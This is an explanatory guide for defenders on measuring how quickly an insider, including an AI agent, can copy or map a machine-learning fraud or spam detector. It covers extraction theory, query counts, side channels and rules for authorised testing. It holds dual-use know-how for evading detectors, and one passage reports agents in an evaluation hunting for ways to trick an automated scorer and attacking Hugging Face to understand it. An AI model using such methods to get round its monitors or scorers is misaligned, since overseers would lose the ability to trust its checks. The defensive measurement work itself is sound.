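# Measuring how few queries an insider needs to learn how a machine-learning detector decides

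## What an insider can learn from a detector's answers

Organisations run machine-learning detectors over much of their daily traffic, such as refunds, expense claims, uploaded files, outgoing email and requests to an AI system. A detector is a trained model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. People who work alongside a detector see many of its answers, and a patient observer who sees enough of them can work out how it decides. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) argues that confidentiality is critical to a spam or fraud detection model's usefulness, because someone who can learn the model can often also avoid detection.

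A defender can measure how fast an insider could learn from a detector's answers. A colleague acts as the insider, observes a known number of answers from the organisation's own detector, and then tries to predict the next ones. The detector's exposure is how much someone with a given kind of access can learn about it from a given number of answers.

### From an input to a verdict

A detector's first step is to turn the thing under examination into features, which are numbers or yes/no facts about it. The model then combines the features into a score. In the simplest design the score is a weighted sum,

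s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the detector flags x when s(x) > T, where T is the threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, concentrated on detectors of this form, since many spam filters had it. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees put something far more tangled in place of the sum, but the comparison with a threshold still comes at the end.

Take an invented refund detector with three features: the amount a in hundreds of dollars, the number r of earlier refunds to the same customer that month, and n, which is 1 if the customer opened the account within the last thirty days and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.4a + 0.8r + 1.5n, and the threshold is 3. A clerk refunds $450 to a long-standing customer who has had one refund already. The score is 2.6 and the refund passes. Next day a $600 refund to a similar customer scores 3.2, and the detector flags it. The clerk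 knows none of these numbers. Still, the clerk now knows that for customers of this kind the verdict changes somewhere between $450 and $600. (It changes at $550.)

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes from pass to flag. Each refund was a query, meaning one input for which the insider observes what the detector does, whether or not the insider chose it. The response is everything the insider, here the clerk, can see after a query, such as a verdict, a score, a reason, a referral to manual review, or a delay.

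A bare verdict, whether a flag or a pass, gives the observer an inequality. It rules out every combination of weights and threshold that would have produced the opposite verdict for that input. Verdicts the observer could have predicted rule out nothing new, so the clerk learns almost nothing from a hundred passed refunds of $20 but a good deal from one surprising flag near the boundary. A score is more informative because it gives an equation instead of an inequality. A counterfactual explanation names a nearby input that would have received the opposite verdict, so the observer gets a point close to the boundary without any search. An abstention gives no verdict and refers the case to a reviewer, but the observer can still learn from it if the organisation refers cases whose scores lie near the threshold.

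Even when the model file is kept secret, how much an insider can learn depends heavily on what the detector returns. In *SoK*, a systematisation of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) complain that researchers use "black-box" both for a service that returns a single label and for one that returns the full gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature. Both services hide the model's parameters, but an observer can learn far more from the gradient.

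### Four kinds of knowledge

The least an insider can learn is one threshold, the value of a single feature at which the verdict flips while all other features stay the same. The clerk's $550 is such a threshold. It is useful, but it can change when another feature changes. For a customer who differs only in having opened an account last week, the verdict flips at $175, which the clerk could not have inferred from the two observations.

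Two refunds that differ only in account age but receive opposite verdicts prove that account age affects the verdict and show in which direction. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. With a few sign witnesses, an insider can make sensible guesses about kinds of refund they have never handled, but can't tell how the features trade off, such as whether a new account counts for more than an extra $300.

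An insider can use a detector's responses to queries to train a surrogate, a copy that predicts the detector's verdicts but need not work the same way internally. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is agreement, the share of held-out inputs (inputs kept back from its training) on which it and the detector give the same verdict. Most of the literature, including *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), calls this fidelity. The figure depends on which inputs the tester holds out. Tramèr and colleagues computed it twice, on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. High agreement can also be misleading because detectors flag so few inputs. If a detector flags 2 inputs in 100, a surrogate that flags none reaches 98% agreement without having learned anything. Its flag agreement,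 the share of the detector's flagged inputs that the surrogate also flags, is zero.

A query curve plots agreement against the number of queries. "Queries to target" is the number of queries after which a surrogate first reaches a preset accuracy.

The most an insider can learn is the exact parameters, here the three weights and the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the coefficients of some linear models and the paths of some decision trees outright. An insider who sees only verdicts can at best recover the ratios between these parameters, which are enough to predict what the detector will flag. This is because, as Lowd and Meek observe, multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not move the boundary.

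This ordering goes by how much the insider knows, which does not always match the effort required. If a service returns gradients, a single query to a linear model reveals its whole weight vector, a result that Oksuz and colleagues take from earlier work by Milli and others. By contrast, Lowd and Meek proved that when all features are yes/no facts, deciding whether a given feature can ever change a linear detector's verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A surrogate can predict most verdicts without showing whether that feature can change one.

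### Why accuracy tests miss it

An accuracy test compares the detector's verdicts with the truth, such as whether a refund was actually fraudulent. Exposure compares an observer's predictions with the detector's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a surrogate can therefore match a target model closely even when the target is inaccurate, and can be accurate enough to be useful without reproducing the target's exact boundary.

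Accuracy tests also leave out what an observer sees, how often, and what the observer knew beforehand. Suppose one clerk's screen shows only whether the refund detector passed or flagged a refund, while another's shows the score to two decimal places. Every accuracy figure is the same for both screens, but the second clerk learns how the detector decides far faster. An exposure figure therefore has no meaning without an access profile, a written statement of what one kind of insider can submit and see, and what that insider already knows. Oksuz and colleagues similarly argue that measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing the same adversary with and without it, holding background knowledge and the query budget fixed. Many of the studies they reviewed changed the query strategy or the surrogate's design at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from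 the explanation.

A defender also can't assume that equally accurate detectors are equally exposed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys evidence that models with nearly the same predictive performance often rely on different features and structures and can differ markedly in robustness, privacy and transparency. It doesn't measure exposure to insiders, but it makes it plausible that a team choosing between two equally accurate detectors could pick the less exposed one with little loss in performance, if somebody had measured the exposure of both.

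### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

Much of the research assumes that the adversary is a customer or a stranger using a public interface, and has to assume that this person starts with some knowledge. Lowd and Meek give their adversary one example that the detector flags and one that it passes, which they consider a small assumption in most domains. They also let the adversary submit inputs directly as features, but acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because in some domains an outsider would struggle to discover what the features are.

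The refund clerk already has months of real examples of both verdicts, and the case-management screen lists the fields that the detector probably uses. The clerk routinely sees the detector's verdict on each case, often with a reason, and later the reviewer's decision. The clerk also reads explanations that the system produced for other people's cases, which Oksuz and colleagues call secondary disclosure. Limiting the clerk's own queries gives little protection against this. The queries also look like normal work, because the clerk can learn by processing refunds and remembering the results, whereas an outsider probing a service has to send traffic that nobody else would send.

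However, an insider usually has less freedom to choose queries. Refunds arrive when customers ask for them, and a clerk who handles forty a day cannot run ten thousand experiments in a week.

Criminal cases show that these conditions occur, but they don't show the learning itself. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases in the US financial sector for CERT, the insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds. In 57 of the 80 cases, the offender relied on authorised access or got round a procedure by non-technical means, and very few offenders held a technical job. On average, insiders had worked for the organisation for more than five years before they began the fraud, which then went undetected for almost 32 months. Among frauds that lasted at least that long and for which investigators had a count,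 all involved at least 18 separate thefts, each of which let the offender observe what the organisation's controls would let through.

Cummings and colleagues found signs that managers who committed fraud kept the monthly losses low. They advise financial firms to look for places where an insider could stay below the level that triggers a check, such as a rule that transactions over $10,000 need a manager's approval. A limit like that is a single threshold that staff can read in a written rule. One offender in the study knew more than staff could learn from the rules, because he was the lead software developer at a credit card company. He got round a check in its rewards program and turned about $300,000 worth of fraudulent points into cash.

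The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Case Analysis* reports a similar pattern in cases submitted by participating organisations. Insiders who committed fraud used the permissions they already had, with little or no sign that they acquired more. They routinely looked customers up in the internal database before touching their accounts. When a fraud brought immediate payment, each payment was under $250, and most such cases involved several payments.

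An insider who repeatedly takes small sums may have learned where a limit lies, but may also be cautious or have a job that only gives access to small sums. Neither collection describes an insider mapping a machine-learning detector, and the Center warns that its researchers may not know which detection mechanism an organisation had in place. The CERT cases come from prosecutions, which are not typical of insider offences. Fraud-monitoring software helped detect only 6% of them, but Cummings and colleagues note that software may have stopped other frauds before they became cases, so this figure is not a catch rate. The two sources do establish that insiders with ordinary access act repeatedly, over long periods, while subject to the controls meant to stop them.

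For the purpose of measurement, an insider is any employee, contractor or AI agent with legitimate access to the detector's responses. This includes a coding agent whose every change goes through a malware scanner. Such an agent can keep a complete record of what passed, and it can submit more in an hour than a clerk does in a month. Even an honest agent collects queries and responses when it keeps revising a file until the scanner accepts it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a deliberate case. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation were looking for a general way to trick its automated scorer, and their attack on another company, Hugging Face, seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how that scorer worked.

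### Where the question came from

Earlier work on adversaries and classifiers assumed that the adversary knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic and asked how many queries an adversary would need to learn enough. Their adversary sees only the detector's verdicts and wants to find an input that passes with little sacrifice, not to copy the model. They call a detector learnable if the number of queries needed grows at most polynomially with the number of features and certain other quantities.

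Eleven years later, Tramèr and colleagues tried to copy the model itself. They trained their own models on the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML, as stand-ins for a victim's, then copied them by querying the services. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The services returned precise confidence scores with each label, which made copying much easier. Without the scores, copies still matched on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, though some needed up to a hundred times as many queries. Later studies used explanations of a model's decisions to copy it, including 13 of the 25 that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed.

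A defender will find the copy more convenient to measure, because its agreement with the detector can be reported without anyone building an input that gets past the detector.

In *We Attack Our Own Models First*, a post on its website dated 1 July 2026, the email-security company Abnormal says its engineers spend weeks trying to defeat a detection model before it ships, including by mapping where its decision boundary sits. It says this testing exposes weaknesses that accuracy metrics don't reveal. The post is the company's own account, written for customers, and gives no query counts or agreement figures.

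## Setting up the exercise: roles, access and rules

Making 2,000 queries could take a clerk ten weeks or an engineer a few minutes. Before anyone sees the detector's answers, the organisation has to decide whose position the testers will take and what will count as a query.

### Writing an access profile

An access profile has to record what the insider can submit, see and already know, and how often answers arrive. It should be specific enough that two testers working from it separately would build the same set-up. An entry such as "sees 'paid' or 'held' on the claim screen the next morning, for claims assigned to them" is about specific enough, whereas "sees the outcome" is too vague.

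Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by six things: the adversary's goal, knowledge of the model, the prediction returned, how explanations arrive, any other data the adversary holds, and the number of queries, including whether each query can depend on earlier answers. Their list is a good check that a profile is complete. The last condition is easy to forget, but it matters because an engineer who picks the next claim after seeing the previous verdict can search for the boundary, while a clerk who takes claims as they arrive cannot.

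The exercise uses an invented insurer whose staff enter and check claims before a filter decides whether to pay them. The filter scores 10,000 claims a week on 20 numerical features, such as the amount claimed, the days since the policy began and the number of earlier claims. Like the refund detector, it compares a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. It holds 1% of claims, or 100 a week, for investigation. Thirty clerks and one AI agent share the processing. An analyst reviews finished claims, and an engineer has a test endpoint, an address to which software under development can send claims for scoring.

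| Insider | Can submit | Sees | Claims a week | Knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Real claims, in order of arrival | Paid or held | 200 | The claim form and the handling manual |
| Analyst | Nothing | Verdict, and score to two decimal places | 500 | The 20 features and their definitions |
| Engineer | Any invented claim | Paid or held | No limit | The 20 features, and that the score is a weighted sum |
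| AI agent | Real claims, in order of arrival | Paid or held | 4,000 | The claim form and the handling manual |

All four can read the values of the 20 features from the claim record. In a real office, some features would come from databases that a clerk can't open. The profile should list those features, because a tester who trains a surrogate on them is no longer measuring how many queries the clerk would need.

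The analyst's advantage is the score, since even a minor change to an input shows up in a model's output probabilities, as *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) points out. The agent's advantage is volume. A clerk sees two held claims in an average week and, if claims fall to clerks at random, none at all in about one week in seven. The agent sees about 40. The engineer gets the same bare verdicts as the clerk but chooses every input. (If the endpoint also returned the score, that would be a fifth profile.)

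The profile should also state how long the insider has to study the detector. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026), which simulates a malicious insider in a company of 100 AI agents, includes patience in the insider's profile. The insider has the whole run and does not need to act quickly. At the invented insurer, a clerk accumulates 10,000 observations in 50 working weeks, provided the filter stays the same, so the profile should also name the detector's version.

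Published query counts seldom fit positions like these. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 AI practitioners about what third parties could do with their systems. Of these practitioners, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Most of the 40 published copying attacks in the paper's comparison needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only 12.2% of respondents reported. In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not choose the inputs. This is roughly the clerk's situation, and researchers have seldom studied it. A 20-feature filter also seems unremarkable, since 27.2% of respondents worked with between 10 and 100 features. However, the survey asked about outsiders rather than insiders, and only 4.8% of respondents' companies were in finance or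 insurance.

### Responses that nobody lists

The practitioners in that survey could report only the channels they knew about, and a profile drafted from a system's design documents has the same weakness. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes such overlooked channels in its entry *Discover AI Model Outputs*. The entry covers outputs, such as class scores, that a system does not need to function and that its owners did not intend users to see. Adversaries may find these outputs in logs or in replies sent between programs.

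To find such outputs, someone should follow one paid claim and one held claim from entry to closure, through every system and desk, and write down each difference a person could notice. It is worth doing this once with a clerk's login and again with an engineer's.

Logs are a good place to begin. If a developer adds a line of code that writes the score to an application log while fixing a fault, and leaves it in, everyone who can open the log can see the same scores as the analyst. Costa (2020), in *Technical Detection Methods for Insider Risk Management*, lists some forty kinds of record that an organisation can use to detect insiders, including help-desk tickets, chat logs and printer logs. The detector's responses can end up in these records too, for instance when an investigator pastes a score into a chat.

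Proofpoint's commercial detector put spam scores in message headers, the technical lines that travel with an email. In 2019 researchers showed that anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the scoring model, and NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records this as a vulnerability.

An alert queue sorted by score can reveal information about the scores even if it doesn't display them. Suppose the insurer's investigators work through a list of the week's 100 held claims, with the highest score at the top. Anyone who sees the list can compare each claim with the next and get 99 inequalities, each between two weighted sums, even though all 100 claims received the same verdict.

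Delays can also reveal the verdict. If the insurer pays most claims overnight and takes three days over held ones, a call-centre employee with no access to the verdict can infer it from the payment date. Zhao and colleagues class attacks that exploit unintended leakage from a system's physical and computational workings as side-channel attacks, and this one needs no equipment.

Appeal letters may reveal more about the detector than any other response an insider can see. If the insurer writes that it held a claim because it came ten days after the policy began, the letter reveals a feature the detector uses and the direction of its effect. If the insurer adds that it would have paid the same claim after sixty days, the letter is a counterfactual explanation, and any clerk who opens the customer's file can read it. Training material is worth checking for the same reason. A one-page guide to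 "what the filter looks for" is already a rough surrogate for the detector, and query limits don't stop an insider from learning from it.

People often forget that test environments exist. *API9:2019 — Improper assets management* warns that staging, beta and older versions of a service often have weaker protection than the production version yet still reach production data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends documenting the requests, responses and rate limits of every interface, and noting which versions are in production and which are in development, according to Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API improper inventory management* (2023). For an exposure exercise, the inventory also needs to record who can see each response, how precise it is, how long after the query it appears and how long it stays readable. The team can decide which responses to withhold after taking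 the measurements.

### A rule for counting queries

Oksuz and colleagues found that "one query" means different things across the studies they reviewed. One request for an explanation may cause the service to run the model many times, and one gradient response can contain a number for every feature. They cite an experiment by Milli and others in which a copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. They recommend reporting the number of external requests, the size and precision of each response, the number of alternative explanations returned and, where possible, the number of internal model runs.

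A defender can turn this into a one-page counting rule. Under the rule below, an input counts if the insider sees how the detector treats it. The defender records everything else alongside the count.

| Event | Adds to the count | Record as well |
|---|---|---|
| The insider sees the verdict on a claim that someone else chose | 1 | That the observation was passive |
| The insider resubmits an identical claim and gets a response | 1 | The number of distinct claims so far |
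| The insider changes a claim and resubmits it | 1 | Which features changed |
| A score, reason or counterfactual comes with the verdict | Nothing extra | How many numbers, to how many decimal places, and any other input it names |
| A letter arrives about a claim already in the count | 0 | Its date and contents |
| An explanation tool runs the filter internally | 0 | The number of runs, if anyone can measure it |

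Passive observations must include the paid claims. Counting only the surprising ones would cut the clerk's 200 queries a week to two and make the clerk seem to learn much faster than they do. Identical resubmissions count because they take effort and leave traces, although they reveal nothing new if the filter always gives the same answer. The number of distinct claims shows how much of the count was repetition.

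A query counts as one no matter how much information it returns, so queries that return different kinds of response must be plotted on separate curves. The analyst and the clerk receive different kinds of response, so each role needs its own curve.

The team should also decide two other cases at the start. If several clerks pool their notes, the team should treat them as one insider and add up their claims, which comes to 6,000 a week for all thirty. Oksuz and colleagues raise a similar problem with outsiders who spread queries across several identities. Observations from before the exercise count as queries if they came from the version of the detector under test, while anything learned from an earlier version counts as prior knowledge.

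The profile then converts a query count into time. A thousand queries take the clerk five weeks, the analyst two weeks and the AI agent less than two days. An engineer whose script sends ten claims a second needs 100 seconds.

### An offline copy or the live system

The testers can work on the live system or on an offline copy, which is a frozen duplicate of the model, its threshold and the code that computes its features. Costa and Spooner (2021), in *Trends in Insider Risk Quantification, Part 3*, advise organisations to run controlled, repeatable tests of their technical controls against insiders in a test environment, not in production. Repeatability is important here because the results depend heavily on luck. A clerk who sees five held claims in the first week gets a better start than one who sees none. The live system allows only one run of a clerk's first year, but on a copy the testers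 can replay that year fifty times with different claims and see how far the results spread.

Before anyone relies on the copy, the team should run a recent week's 10,000 claims through it and compare its verdicts with those on record, checking each of the 100 holds. A mismatch usually means the copy computes some feature differently or has an old threshold.

Even a perfect copy of the model lacks the system around it. It sends no letters and has no queue, so the testers have to add those responses back from the inventory. It also lacks any other checks that act on the same case. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint says that the score in the headers was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also ran a second engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint had reason to stress these points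 because it was defending its product, but a surrogate that matches one component could still predict poorly which messages get through.

Production includes all of this, but testing there carries risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate a real attack on the live systems of financial firms, including some insurers. It lists denial-of-service incidents, unexpected crashes and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks. In an exposure exercise, invented claims can also slip into the data on which the insurer later retrains the filter, and an investigator may waste time on a customer who does not exist. A live run can also miss things that a copy would show, because it yields few held claims in a short time and the filter may change partway through the count.

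For most detectors, it is sensible to count queries on the copy and only observe the production system. A tester with a clerk's login spends a week on the claims floor, submits nothing, and notes every response that appears. Two hundred claims are few for training a surrogate but may be enough to find a response that the inventory missed. Costa and Spooner don't specify how real a simulation has to be to be "real enough". For this exercise, the copy is real enough if the tester sees what the insider would have seen on the live system.

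### Authorisation, target and separation

An engineer who sends 50,000 invented claims through a test endpoint leaves the same log entries whether or not anyone approved the test. The detector's owner should therefore sign a written authorisation that names the testers, their accounts, the detector version, the dates, the maximum number of queries and the conditions for stopping. It should also limit the work to training a surrogate and handing it over for scoring, and forbid building claims designed to get past the filter. For each control, Costa recommends a test plan that lists the prerequisites, the specific actions and the points at which someone confirms the expected result. The same format works here.

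The team must set the target accuracy before the first query, because anyone who has seen the finished curve can pick an accuracy that makes the detector look as safe or as exposed as they like. Overall agreement alone is not enough, because holds are so rare. A workable target is for the surrogate to predict at least 90 of a week's 100 holds and wrongly predict a hold for at most 10 of the 9,900 paid claims.

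To prove that nobody changed the target, the team can write it in a document with the counting rule and the stopping conditions, compute the document's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text), and give the hash to someone outside the exercise. Ferrel did this before collecting any data. The simulation then contradicted the main prediction, because colleagues suspected the adaptive insider less than they suspected a randomly chosen innocent agent. Because the original prediction was on file, nobody could present that result as the expected one. Ferrel also logged six departures from the plan, and an exposure exercise should keep a similar log.

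The red team, the people who play the insider, must not include anyone who built the detector. Builders know which features have large weights and can't set that knowledge aside when they choose a query or design a surrogate. The EU's penetration-testing rules address the related problem of firms that test themselves by requiring external testers for every third test. Article 15, as reproduced by Springlex (2025), requires an internal team to have a lead and at least two other members, all with at least 12 months' employment. It also requires a policy that covers conflicts of interest. The rules don't mention copying a detector, but a firm could sensibly borrow them.

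Somebody outside both groups should act as referee. The referee keeps the offline copy and the held-out claims, answers the red team's queries in the form the profile allows, and scores the surrogates. Verdicts on the held-out claims do not count as queries, because the red team never sees them.

The European Commission also lets a control team, the small group that runs a penetration test from inside the firm, give information or access to testers who get stuck. In an exposure exercise, such help changes the profile being tested. If the referee tells a tester playing the clerk that the score is a weighted sum, the run no longer measures how many queries the clerk would need, and the team has to report it under a new profile.

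Secrecy matters less here than in a penetration test, where, according to the Commission, staff who know about the test are likely to be more alert than usual. An offline run has no staff to alert, but secrecy still matters for the week on the claims floor and would matter in any test of whether the organisation's monitoring of staff queries detects the probing.

### Custody of the results, and of what the testers know

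A successful exercise produces the surrogate it warns about. Anyone who holds the surrogate can test unlimited claims on it in private, with no entry in the insurer's logs. Deleting it is not enough if the transcripts survive, because the queries and responses in them are enough to train another. The transcripts also contain customers' data. Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary controls for stored explanation reports: authentication, access only for those who need it, encryption, limits on retention, and a log of who opened what. Surrogates and transcripts need the same controls, with a named custodian and a deletion date. The offline copy needs them too if it holds real claims. OWASP, as Barracuda reports it, advises keeping real data out of non-production systems or securing those systems to the same standard as production.

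The team can delete the transcripts and still compare this year's detector with next year's. The custodian can keep the frozen copy, the scripts and their random seeds in locked storage and regenerate the transcripts when someone needs them. The circulated report should include the query curves but not the weights.

It is harder to control what the testers remember. Someone who has spent three weeks playing the clerk, with a surrogate to consult, may understand the filter better than any real clerk does, which makes them an insider risk too. The best protection is to choose people who have no part in submitting, approving or paying claims and who won't move into such a job while this version of the filter is running. External testers don't handle the organisation's claims, but they take the knowledge outside it, so their contract has to cover that knowledge.

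Automation leaves the testers with less to remember. If a script sends the queries and trains the surrogate, the testers need to see only the curve, not the surrogate's weights. A script can also start afresh each time, whereas a person who plays the clerk a second time remembers the first run, which makes the detector look more exposed than it is. For the same reason, if the red team uses an AI agent, someone has to clear its memory and saved files between runs.

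## How many queries theory says are needed

Before the red team sends its first query, the referee can calculate roughly how many queries each insider should need. The team can then compare the measured count with this estimate. If the estimate for the engineer is a few hundred queries but the script reports success after twelve, the script probably has a bug, or the test endpoint returns information that nobody listed.

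### Finding one threshold

Suppose the insurer's filter looked only at the amount claimed and held every claim above some limit between $0 and $10,000. The engineer wants to locate that limit to within $10 and starts with an invented claim for $5,000. If the filter lets it through, the limit is higher and the next claim is for $7,500; if the filter holds it, the next claim is for $2,500. Each verdict halves the interval containing the limit, so after k verdicts it is 10,000/2ᵏ dollars wide, which is $9.77 after ten verdicts.

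A clerk, who can't choose the amounts, knows only that the limit lies between the highest paid claim and the lowest held one. If amounts fall evenly across the range, n claims leave gaps of about 10,000/n dollars, so the clerk needs on the order of 1,000 claims to get within $10. Narrowing the limit down to a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε verdicts with random inputs, but only about log₂(1/ε) when each input is chosen to halve the remaining range. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) uses the same comparison to show what a learner gains by choosing its own examples.

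Real claim amounts cluster, and a clerk who rarely sees claims near the limit will take longer to locate it in dollars. But a rough estimate then causes few wrong predictions, because few claims fall in the uncertain range. Theorists therefore usually define ε as the share of ordinary inputs on which the surrogate and the detector disagree (one minus agreement). With that definition, the clerk still needs about 1/ε claims, however the amounts cluster.

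### Solving for the weights from scores

The real filter has 20 weights and a threshold T. It holds a claim when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ − T > 0.

If a screen shows the exact value of the left-hand side, each claim gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, and 21 claims are enough to solve for them all. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. Undoing the conversion recovers the sum, so extracting a model with d features takes exactly d + 1 queries. Their attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

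The insider doesn't have to choose the inputs. The 21 claims only have to be linearly independent, meaning that no equation can be derived from the others. Ordinary claims usually meet this condition, unless one feature duplicates another. The analyst, who can't submit anything, could therefore collect enough exact scores in a few hours.

Two details of the analyst's screen raise that figure. The screen rounds scores to two decimal places, so each equation can be wrong by up to 0.005, and solving 21 equations can magnify these errors badly when the claims are similar. The analyst can average the errors out by using more claims. If the screen shows the weighted sum without subtracting T, the scores reveal the weights but not the threshold. The analyst then has to look for T between the highest score among paid claims and the lowest score among held claims, and sees only about five held claims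 a week.

### A floor from counting bits

No strategy can extract more information than the responses contain, and a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. Suppose the filter stores each weight in 8 bits, as one of 256 values. Since verdicts can't reveal the overall scale of the weights and threshold, we can set T to 1 and count only the 20 weights. That leaves 256²⁰, or 2¹⁶⁰, possible filters. There are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of n verdicts, and an insider can't tell apart two filters that give the same sequence. So no insider can be sure of identifying the filter from fewer than 160 verdicts.

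The minimum number of queries falls when each response can carry more information. If each response can take 256 values, it carries up to 8 bits, and 20 responses might be enough. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and carries up to about 6.7 bits, so the minimum is 25 queries. Adding a third verdict, "referred to a reviewer", to "paid" and "held" lowers the minimum for verdicts from 160 to 101.

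The clerk's minimum is much higher than 160 queries, because nearly every verdict is "paid", which the clerk could have guessed. When the filter holds 1% of claims, a verdict on an ordinary claim provides about 0.08 bits on average. The clerk therefore needs about 2,000 claims, or ten weeks of work, to get 160 bits. The engineer avoids this by composing claims that the filter seems equally likely to pay or hold.

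This floor applies to an insider who wants the weights themselves. Building a surrogate takes less information, because many of the 2¹⁶⁰ filters give the same verdict on almost every claim and the insider can use any of them. The floor does not guarantee that a practical method exists, but one does for a single threshold. There are 1,000 possible $10 intervals, which take about 10 bits to tell apart, and repeatedly halving the range finds the right one in 10 verdicts.

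### Halving with 20 features

Lowd and Meek extended the halving search to linear detectors with many continuous features. The insider starts with one flagged input and one passed input and searches along the line between them until two points with opposite verdicts are very close together. The insider then finds how far each feature must move from there to cross the boundary, and these distances give the ratios between the features' weights. Each distance is found by another halving search, so ten times more precision takes only three or four more verdicts per feature.

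Their theorem is about finding an input that passes the detector, not copying the detector. Given a fixed cost for changing each feature, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a passing input whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The proof assumes nothing about ordinary traffic, so the theorem gives no figure for how often a copy would agree with the detector. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of the weights. An insider can recover them to a relative accuracy of ε with a number of queries that grows with log(1/ε), provided every weight is either zero or within a known range of sizes.

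Lowd and Meek also gave an efficient algorithm for yes/no features. But a search can't keep halving the range of a feature with only two values, and their NP-completeness result applies to such features. An estimate based on halving is therefore too optimistic for a filter that uses mostly yes/no features.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the search as a case of active learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels are hard to get and the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. An insider probing a detector also chooses inputs, and the detector supplies the labels. They observe that if an active-learning algorithm composes its own inputs and learns a type of model from q labels, an insider can use it to copy a detector of that type with q queries. A defender can therefore look up counts that other researchers have already worked out. For linear detectors whose boundary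 passes through the origin, they cite an algorithm that needs about 2d log(1/ε) queries. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 266 if the logarithm is to base 2.

In this result, ε is the distance between the true weights and the copied ones after both are scaled to length 1, not the share of claims the copy misclassifies. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that the usual error rate is not the natural measure because a learner who invents inputs isn't tied to any distribution of traffic. A distance of 0.01 could cause almost no wrong predictions at one insurer and many at another, depending on how many claims lie close to the boundary.

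Active learning also covers people who can select inputs but not create them. An engineer who can score any claim in a stack of real ones could pick those whose verdicts seem most uncertain. A clerk who could preview claims and decline the obvious ones would also save queries, but not as many, because they would have to decide on each claim before seeing the next. The clerks at the invented insurer can't select claims in either way.

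### How much it matters if responses reveal distance

The estimates so far depend on who chooses the inputs. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, asks what happens when responses also reveal how close an input is to the boundary. Counterfactual explanations and referrals of borderline cases reveal this distance, but random referrals do not.

The number of queries needed depends on how flexible the detector is, which theorists measure by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which detectors of that type can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. On a chart of two features, a straight boundary can separate three points in all eight ways, from flagging none to flagging all three, provided the points are not all in a line. No four points allow all sixteen patterns, so the VC dimension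 is 3. With 20 features it is 21, which the estimates here round to d = 20.

Gaikwad's two rates, with constants left out, are:

- about d/ε queries, in the worst case, when responses reveal nothing about distance;
- about d log(1/ε) queries when they do.

With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, the first rate gives 2,000 queries and the second gives 133. In Gaikwad's experiments on seven tasks, responses with counterfactuals also reduced the number of queries needed, by factors of about 5 to 200 compared with verdicts alone.

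These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The full expression for the slower rate has an extra factor of log(1/ε), which would turn 2,000 into about 13,300. It also has a factor for referrals, so if the detector refers 30% of cases at random, an insider needs about 1.4 times as many queries. The faster rate requires that the detector refer only inputs within a distance comparable to ε of the boundary. It also requires that the verdict change no more than once as an input moves in certain directions. Linear detectors and decision trees of limited depth meet this second condition, but detectors that flag many separate pockets of inputs may not.

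An ε of 0.01 is also too lax for this filter, because a surrogate that never predicts a hold achieves it. The exercise's target allows 20 mistakes in 10,000 claims, so ε = 0.002. At that target, the slower rate gives 10,000 queries, five times as many as at ε = 0.01, while the faster rate gives 179, only about a third more.

### Who the slower rate applies to

The slower rate is a worst case, and the number of queries needed depends on the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient is defined using all the detectors of the same type that differ from the real one on at most a share r of traffic. At least one of these detectors gives a different verdict from the real one on some share of traffic, and that share is divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r from ε upwards and all detectors of the type that could be the real one. It lies between 1 and 1/ε, and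 Gaikwad's count for responses that don't reveal distance is proportional to it.

When a detector uses a single threshold, other detectors that nearly match it differ from it only on inputs in a narrow band around that threshold. The band contains a share r of traffic on each side, so the coefficient is 2. Once an insider knows roughly where the threshold is, only inputs in the band are worth querying.

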